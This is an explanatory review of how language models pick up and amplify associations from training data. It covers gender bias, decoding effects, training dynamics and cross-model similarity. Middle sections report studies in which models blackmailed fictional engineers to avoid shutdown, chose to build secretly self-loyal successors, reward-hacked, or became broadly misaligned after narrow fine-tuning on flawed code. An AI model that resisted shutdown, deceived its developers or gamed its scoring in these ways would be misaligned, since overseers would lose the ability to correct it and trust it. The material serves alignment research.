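The rise from 0.25 to 0.35 is weaker evidence of amplification than it appears, because the corpus score counts individual words, while the model score counts whole responses and excludes mixed ones. Suppose a model writes about two people at a time and makes each a man with a probability of 80%, matching its corpus. Both are men in 64% of the texts and both are women in 4%, so 94% of the texts left after excluding the mixed ones are male. This exclusion could account for part of the rise.

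### Copying a skew and amplifying it

A model copies a skew if it reproduces the proportions in its training data, and amplifies it if its output is more skewed than the data. Even if a model's probabilities match the data exactly, its output can be more skewed, depending on how software chooses tokens from those probabilities.

Suppose "The engineer said that" continues with "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30% of the time, and the model's probabilities match. Sampling from those probabilities 1,000 times gives about 700 sentences with "he" and 300 with "she". Always choosing the most likely word gives 1,000 sentences with "he", even though the model's probabilities are accurate. Lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution before sampling, has a milder effect. A temperature of 0.7 raises the share of "he" to 77%.

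A developer might still want the model to pick the most likely word because it is the best single guess. Always answering "he" matches the corpus 70% of the time, compared with only 58% for sampling (0.7² + 0.3²). Thaler and colleagues found that the sampling method had little effect on the gender balance of OLMo's responses, but none of their four methods always chose the most likely token.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found the same problem in an image classifier. Men were 70% of the people in training images that contained a keyboard, but 83% in the classifier's predictions. Across all images, it labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. After Wang and Russakovsky changed the classifier's score threshold for "man" so that the two overall rates matched, an average measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Nearly all of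 the measured amplification had come from turning scores into labels, so removing it did not require retraining.

### How an occupational bias forms

In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) tracked when a language model learned gender stereotypes during training, which its final outputs cannot show. The model was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They trained it for 40 passes over 90 million words of Wikipedia, and did this from three random starting points. For 54 occupation words, they measured where each word's vector lay on an axis separating words such as "he" from words such as "she".

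During roughly the first third of the first pass, an occupation's word count was the only good predictor of its bias. Word count then lost its predictive power, while the correlation between bias and the gender balance of the US workforce rose to about 0.4. The difference between an occupation's PMI with male words and with female words also became a better predictor. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times, became associated with women earlier than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times, although both ended with a strong female association. This fits the evidence that frequency mainly affects when a model learns something, but "nurse" also has a higher PMI with female words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

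The bias in a word's vector can differ from the bias in a language model's output. Suppose 70% of all gendered words in a corpus are male, but only 60% of those near "librarian" are. The PMI of "librarian" with female words is 0.64 bits higher than with male words, so its vector may lean female. A language model completing a sentence about a librarian should still produce "he" more often than "she".

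The network gradually concentrated most of its information about gender in a single number within each word's vector. Three rounds of finding a gender axis in the vectors and removing it greatly reduced the bias and barely affected the model's predictions. But the first round increased the male bias in the vectors while reducing the female bias, so an incomplete correction can introduce a new imbalance.

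### Text about AI

Corpora also contain fiction, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A chatbot's prompt often describes the speaker as an AI assistant, and the model may have learned from these texts about AI what an AI is likely to do next. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls the possible result self-fulfilling misalignment, in which training on depictions of misaligned AI makes a system behave the same way. A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve.

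Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses longer and higher-quality documents. The first model used the ordinary corpus. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with other web text. The last two used the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

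To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4.5, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, based on articles and similar sources, the researchers generated thousands of documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The base models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

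| Training data | Questions with related documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding text about aligned behaviour had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to questions without related documents. The evidence that text about misaligned AI makes models worse is less convincing. The tests presented the options in both orders, so a model with no preference would score 50%. Adding this text therefore moved the model from a slight preference for the aligned option to almost no preference, and only on questions with related documents. Removing text about AI lowered the scores, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as hostile depictions, so we can't tell which mattered.

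Passages in which an AI faces this kind of choice probably make up much less than 1% of ordinary text, so the synthetic documents, with a 1% share, may have had few competing passages, as planted documents with a rare trigger phrase do. The experiment did not count the competing passages.

### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models the same way, on 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. The difference was smaller than before post-training, but it remained.

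The effect of the negative documents did not persist after post-training, when the model trained on them scored better than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Post-training slightly worsened the score of the model trained on text about aligned AI, perhaps because the safety examples dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking.

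The documents worked nearly as well when added only in an extra final stage of 1 billion tokens. In the post-trained models, this gave a rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were added throughout training. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points. Each condition had only one training run, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning.

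Anthropic has applied a similar idea to its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* quotes the company as attributing this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that training on documents about Claude's written principles and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour even in tests very different from that material. Training on prompts close to the blackmail test reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate assessment. These results support training on positive text, but they do not show what caused the original behaviour.

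### Descriptions against demonstrations

Tice and colleagues tested small models, and only on choices between two options. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used models with up to 110 billion parameters and up to 1 billion tokens of midtraining. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, and wrote documents about dispatchers who either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflicted.

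After 190 million tokens of midtraining on charter documents, the largest model followed the charter in 90% of these cases. This agrees with *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which found that identical fine-tuning could produce different values depending on the documents a model had been trained on beforehand. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with examples that favoured profit, the rate of following the charter fell to 13%. In the reverse experiment, a similar change cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

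The fine-tuning data were more one-sided than the figure of 2% suggests, because every example that distinguished between the motives favoured profit. The other 98% fit both motives equally well, so they gave the model no reason to prefer the charter. The examples favouring profit also had the same format as the test, whereas the midtraining documents described dispatchers from the outside. The model had learned what the charter required and still endorsed it in ordinary conversation about as often as before, but did not follow it when choosing crews.

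Midtraining also had a limited effect on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. It raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described those rules instead of demonstrating them. But Hu, Wright and colleagues reported in 2025 that documents discussing a behaviour without demonstrating it could make a model do it more or less often. Developers' own data may work better than the data in these experiments, but companies publish few details about it.

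### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehaviour

A small number of bad demonstrations can also change behaviour far outside their subject. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how the model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with a request for examples for a security course.

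The course request matters if a model treats training examples as evidence about who is writing. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the assistant it is imitating being malicious. A malicious assistant inserts a security flaw 90% of the time, and a careful one 5% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of malice by 18, so three examples raise its probability from 1% to 98%. If the user asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would provide it, and the odds would not change. Gradient descent can have a similar result without carrying out this calculation, if the model already represents the difference between careful and malicious writers.

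Likelihood training on the flawed code does not require the broad change, since a model could learn to write bad code and behave as before on other subjects. The fine-tuning data contain no examples from those subjects, so the narrow and broad solutions can have the same loss, just as a shortcut and the intended rule can fit the same data.

### Why models learn the broad pattern

The broad solution may be easier to reach because it reuses something the model has already learned. Suppose a careless answer starts with a probability of 1% in every subject, and its logit depends on two weights that start at zero. One weight acts in every subject with a strength of 3, and the other acts only in code with a strength of 1. Gradient descent changes the first weight three times as fast, and each change has three times the effect, so the first weight accounts for nine-tenths of the logit's rise in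 code. When the logit has risen by 5 in code, it has risen by 4.5 in other subjects. Careless answers then have a probability of 60% in code and 48% in other subjects.

Evidence from real models is broadly consistent with this. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one. In the paper's own experiments, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misbehaviour outside the training subject usually increased as the loss on the narrow data fell. They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules. None led to a clearly narrower solution at the same loss, though other ways of training might.

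Nadaf looked for the shared structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical responses after describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded the difference in its internal activations. The directions of this difference overlapped across four subjects far more than chance would predict. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

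However, blocking these directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not produce a model that was bad in only one subject. The security-course comparison also gave a different result at this scale. The model trained on unexplained flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the model trained on code for a course. The expected difference appeared only in the gradients, where it was small.

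Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked what pretraining text such directions might come from. They found internal features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated those features. The highest-ranked documents often concerned villains, domination or manipulation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an explanation that fits this result, in which flawed code suits a dark character from the training text better than it suits a competent assistant. That paper proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

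Fine-tuning on the web documents themselves did not reliably produce coherent misalignment, even after Vetter and colleagues turned them into questions and answers. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, the rate of coherent misalignment reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. Both the content and the way the text was written therefore contributed. Synthetic text does not seem to be essential, because Zhang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with human answers from a chemistry forum. Both the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers had some effect, but the effect of the lowest-rated ones was larger.

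### How reliable the effect is

Most studies of emergent misalignment ask a few dozen questions or fewer and have another language model score the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the results depend on the questions, the scoring model and the thresholds, and that some apparent misalignment may be a loss of ability. They tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, excluding items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning alone explains the effect. But models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in what they did wrong, so a single "broad pattern" is too simple a description.

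Small features of the data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes most of an apparent recovery from misalignment to a difference in response length between the datasets. A few good examples had seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. When the researchers equalised the lengths, models could again become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

Model size matters too, but smaller models can also show the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on flawed code and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Vetter and colleagues used harmful medical, legal and security advice and produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35% in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, so bad advice seems to be a stronger trigger than bad code.

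Schreiber and Goldstein also found that broad misbehaviour appeared late in training, usually after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task. In five of seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the gain on the task. Nadaf found that the first training step already pushed the model towards misaligned answers. The two findings are compatible because a rare answer's logit can rise well before the answer appears often enough for a test to detect it.

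Early stopping has been more successful than adding reassuring text about AI. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about aligned AI did not prevent emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried a more specific approach with Llama 3.3 70B, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as a way to help developers find those flaws. The documents were meant to stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned elsewhere, but they did not.

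## Whether different likelihood-trained systems learn the same associations

Language models that reached the lowest possible loss on the same corpus would learn the same associations, but real models can miss that minimum in different ways. Developers also use different network designs, losses, corpora and post-training, any of which could make their models' associations differ.

### One design, several random seeds

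A random seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five Pythia runs with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the KL divergence between the runs' next-token distributions on 4,662 tokens of held-out text and found four phases:

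| Training steps | Divergence between runs | What the models' predictions follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | A nearly uniform distribution |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Overall token frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Context, for the first time |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models | Context, more and more accurately |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs moved closer to the corpus but further from one another. For example, suppose the toy corpus follows "The capital of Vanuatu is" with Port Vila 90% of the time and Nouméa 10% of the time, and two models start by giving each city 50%. Later, one model gives Port Vila 75% and the other gives it 98%. Their divergences from the corpus have fallen from 0.53 bits to 0.10 and 0.12 bits, but the second model's divergence from the first has risen from zero to 0.62 bits.

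By the end of training, the runs made very similar predictions for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the". Their predictions for rare tokens differed more than they had before training. Averaged over all tokens, the smallest models' predictions differed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Chance therefore seems to matter most for the associations that get the weakest training signal.

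### Transformers, Mamba and RWKV

A transformer can directly access every earlier token in its context. Mamba and RWKV are newer designs that process text in order and keep a fixed-size memory of what came before. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tests whether models with these three designs learn in the same way.

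Researchers trained 18 models on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, using six random seeds for each of three designs, the Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV. For a given seed, all three designs read the same sequences at the same steps. The researchers also included existing Pythia and GPT-2 transformers with up to 12 billion parameters, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints. They measured the log probability each checkpoint gave to one word in each of 77,999 sentences that appeared in none of the models' training data.

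Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict these log probabilities from three simple measures: the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and the similarity between its vector and the average vector of the words before it. At their peak, these measures together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The peak came early in training, when a model predicts mostly from word frequency. The share then fell sharply, though never below 50%. It fell furthest, and ended lowest, in the largest Pythia models, which were the most capable in the study.

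The predictions of all three designs first resembled overall word frequencies, then the probabilities from longer and longer n-grams, as the simplicity bias would suggest. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities of the 18 new models had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another, even between different designs. The timing of the phases varied. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them later than the smaller.

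The comparison between designs covers only small models early in training. The Mamba models had 130 million parameters and the RWKV models 169 million. Each trained for 4,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion tokens for the existing Pythia models. All the evidence from larger or longer-trained models comes from transformers.

Two models' surprisals can also differ greatly despite a high correlation. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that predict only from word frequency would have a correlation near one even if one were much more confident than the other. Differences can also be large because word probabilities vary so widely. If surprisals have a standard deviation of 4 bits in both models, a correlation of 0.93 still leaves a typical difference of 1.5 bits, nearly a factor of three in probability. This may explain how Michaelov and colleagues found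 close agreement during the same early period in which Fehlauer and colleagues found models diverging.

Comparisons of models' internal features also suggest that changing a model's design makes little more difference than changing its random seed. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a Pythia model and a Mamba model of similar size, both trained on the Pile. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal values down into simpler features, and matched each Pythia feature to the most correlated Mamba feature over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same model.

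Most of the best-matched features were simple and responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples, so a lower correlation does not always mean that a model lacks the association.

### Grounding beyond co-occurrence counts

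Designs can differ more on associations that require a model to find a particular earlier word. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied one such case in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*. Symbol grounding is the connection between a word and what it refers to. The researchers trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children, which include descriptions of the scene. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, so a model had to learn that the "book" in the scene and the spoken "book" belonged together.

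They measured grounding as the drop in a spoken noun's surprisal when the scene mentioned the matching object instead of a different one. They tested 100 nouns in sentence patterns the models had not seen in training. They also counted how many 512-token stretches of the training data contained both tokens for a noun and calculated how much of the variation in grounding between nouns this count explained.

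| Design | Grounding during training | Share explained by co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Keeps growing | Rises, then falls |
| Mamba-2 | Keeps growing | Rises, then falls |
| LSTM | Stays small | Keeps rising |

The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had the same training data and next-token loss as the other models but hardly learned to use the scene. A model's design can therefore determine whether it learns an association at all. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that an LSTM compresses everything it has read and cannot look up a specific earlier item. Mamba-2 also has a fixed-size memory but did learn to use the scene, so compression alone cannot be the reason.

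In the transformer, grounding depended largely on a few attention heads (the parts that copy information between positions). Switching off the roughly seven heads that carried information from the object in the scene to the point of prediction raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads made almost no difference. In a 12-layer transformer that saw images instead of scene descriptions, grounding again grew while the share explained by co-occurrence peaked and then declined, though the effect was weaker.

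Wu and colleagues conclude that later grounding relies on more than surface co-occurrence. The result is consistent with the models learning only what the likelihood objective rewards, because using the scene to predict a spoken word lowers the loss. The correlation with co-occurrence counts would also weaken during training if counts mainly affected how soon a model learns each noun. More common nouns would improve first, making the correlation strong, and rarer nouns would then catch up. Raw counts are also a crude measure, since a noun's two tokens can often appear in the same stretch of text without either predicting the other well.

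### Masked and diffusion models

Masked language models such as BERT learn to fill in a fixed share of hidden tokens, using the text on both sides of each gap. A masked diffusion model trains with a random share hidden, anywhere from none to all, and writes by starting from a fully hidden text and filling it in over several steps. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) gives its loss, which for a text with a share t of its tokens hidden is

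loss = −(1/t) × Σ log P(hidden token given the visible tokens)

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical work connecting the loss used to train diffusion language models to maximum likelihood through a lower bound on the log-likelihood. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) says the main difference is that ordinary models predict tokens from left to right, while diffusion models learn to predict them in random orders.

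A perfect model would give a text the same probability whatever order it predicted the words in. In the toy corpus, the probability that a sentence is about France is 0.9 and the probability of Paris given France is 0.99, so the pair has a probability of 0.891. If the model predicts the city first, Paris has a probability of 0.891 and France then follows with a probability of 1, which gives the same result. The same distribution over whole texts therefore minimizes the loss for both orders.

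When training is limited, the order in which a model predicts tokens still matters because it determines which contexts the model learns to predict from. A diffusion model has to predict "Vanuatu" from "Port Vila" whenever the country is hidden and the city is visible. This is consistent with the finding that models trained to fill in hidden text do better on reversed facts.

Learning to predict tokens in any order also takes longer than learning to predict them left to right. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) used the same network for both kinds of training and found that the any-order version learned much more slowly at first. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a left-to-right model and a masked diffusion model on 50 million tokens of children's stories. The left-to-right model began to overfit after 14,000 steps, or about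 4.6 passes through the data, while the diffusion model was still improving when training ended at 20,000 steps.

The left-to-right model began 99.8% of its stories with the same word, whereas 93.4% of the diffusion model's five-word openings were unique. These figures do not show which model was closer to its corpus, because many children's stories begin alike. The diffusion model also made more grammatical mistakes.

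*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that diffusion models gain more from repeated data but may need over 100 times as much computation in training to reach their full potential. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on text split into single characters first improved on new text and later began to copy its training text. The number of training steps before copying began was proportional to the size of the training set.

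*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compares masked and next-token training using pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. Both models in a pair used the same data and nearly the same recipe, but one filled in hidden tokens using text on both sides, and the other predicted the next token from earlier text. The masked models were better at classification and search, and the next-token models were better at generating text.

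These differences persisted when Weller and colleagues switched the models' training objectives. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a masked model with 400 million parameters outperformed a next-token model with 1 billion parameters that had received extra masked training. By contrast, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that next-token training followed by masked training worked better than masked training alone. The length of the second stage may explain the disagreement, since Weller and colleagues used at most 50 billion tokens for it, a small fraction of the original training.

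Task scores are weak evidence of which associations a model has learned. The limited evidence available suggests that models that are similar overall can still differ in detail. Fehlauer and colleagues found that masked models with different seeds also became less similar and then slowly more similar, at least after the first 20,000 steps. Yet BERT and a retrained RoBERTa, both masked models trained on the same text, differed greatly in how much they relied on the word that most often appears with a subject.

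### Errors that models share

Deployed models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them shows how similar they are but not why. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They used results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
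|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace, two models agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more when wrong, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

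Random choice is a low baseline because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. Suppose every model that errs on a question picks the three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Two such models will agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), even if they choose independently. Training on similar text could easily make models favor the same wrong answers. For example, other models trained on web text might share GPT-J's mistake about who owns Bell Labs.

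Shared preferences might also explain why accurate models agree more. As models improve, a larger share of their errors may come from questions where the available text favours a wrong answer or the answer key is wrong.

Agreement of this kind can lead many firms to reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of the models' agreement may reflect real differences between applicants.

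### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models respond similarly even to open-ended requests, which have no correct answer. They collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 such requests and reported detailed results for 25 models. To measure similarity, they converted the responses to vectors with an embedding model and calculated the cosine similarity between them. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, while a smaller group of responses compared it to a weaver.

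In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the study lacked a suitable baseline. It compared its results only with the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher because they share a topic and a format. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that this comparison is not a matched baseline.

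Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs of these responses had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the baseline rate, so part of the effect remains.

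They also rejected the claim that the metaphors for time fall into two groups. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, with many other images making up the rest. In responses that the original researchers shared, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. The responses were still heavily concentrated on the river, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

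Rewording the request increased variety. The most effective versions reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, though they did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues left the main question open because they had no human answers for comparison. They had tried to collect some but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

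Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, did have a human baseline. They used 390 requests in 13 languages, each with about three answers from different volunteers, and generated 448,500 responses with 23 open-weight models. All three studies used the same embedding model, so their results can go in one table:

| Responses compared | Study | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
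| Different requests | Schaeffer and colleagues | 0.11 |
| Same request, different people | Davey and colleagues | 0.66 |
| Same request, different ideas from models | Schaeffer and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Same request, different models | Davey and colleagues | 0.75 |
| Same request, different models | Jiang and colleagues | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Same request, one model | Davey and colleagues | 0.86 |

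The studies used different requests, so comparisons between them are only approximate. In the multilingual study, different models gave more similar answers than different people did in 12 of the 13 languages, but in Basque people's answers were more similar. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave more similar answers than people did, and the other eight all included a very small model that often wrote incoherently outside English.

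This is better evidence than the original study provided, but it does not show that models share more ideas than people do. The models' answers were on average four times as long as people's, and chatbots also tend to share a style. Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length by cutting every response to 500 characters, which hardly changed the results, but they did this only for repeated answers from one model. They compared answers from different models at full length, using a single embedding model.

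The gap in variety between people's answers and one model's repeated answers was larger in languages that the model translated into more accurately. Davey and colleagues found no consistent link between this gap and a language's grammar or the amount of text available in it. The pattern persisted after they excluded cases where models often answered in the wrong language, so incoherent output does not seem to explain it. They did not vary training or post-training, so they could not establish why more competent models give less varied answers.

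### Objective, data and post-training

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction may be the main reason models go through the same phases. Their results support this across different model designs, but they do not fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Both of their corpora were large collections of mostly English text, and replacing the word statistics of one with those of the other barely changed the results. Large English corpora have similar word frequencies and common phrases. A rare fact may appear in only one corpus, so models that agree on common patterns may still differ on rare facts.

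The likelihood objective alone does not explain why models would give more similar answers than people do. Suppose 60% of people asked for a metaphor about time choose a river, 30% a thief and 10% a weaver. Two people picked at random will give the same answer 46% of the time. Two models that reproduced these proportions exactly would also match 46% of the time, however similar their training. For models to match more often, either their training text must be less varied than people's answers, or something besides the objective must concentrate their answers.

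Sampling is one possible cause. At each step, both Jiang and colleagues and Davey and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. If the choice of metaphor depended on a single token, this would remove the weaver metaphor and raise the rate of matches from 46% to 56%.

Post-training is another possible cause. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and others, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that a model's code varied less than the code in its training set, and that the gap was larger in models trained with human feedback. But less variety within each model makes two models more alike only if both narrow to the same answers.

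Davey and colleagues found more varied answers from the OLMo 2 and Mistral models and speculated that these had lighter post-training, but did not test this. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and training on text written by other models as possible causes of the similarity between models, but also leave the question open. Researchers could isolate the effect of post-training by comparing models from several developers before and after it, with human answers to the same requests as a baseline. They could then train one model design on corpora that share no documents, to measure how much of the remaining similarity comes from shared documents and how much from patterns found in any large body of text.
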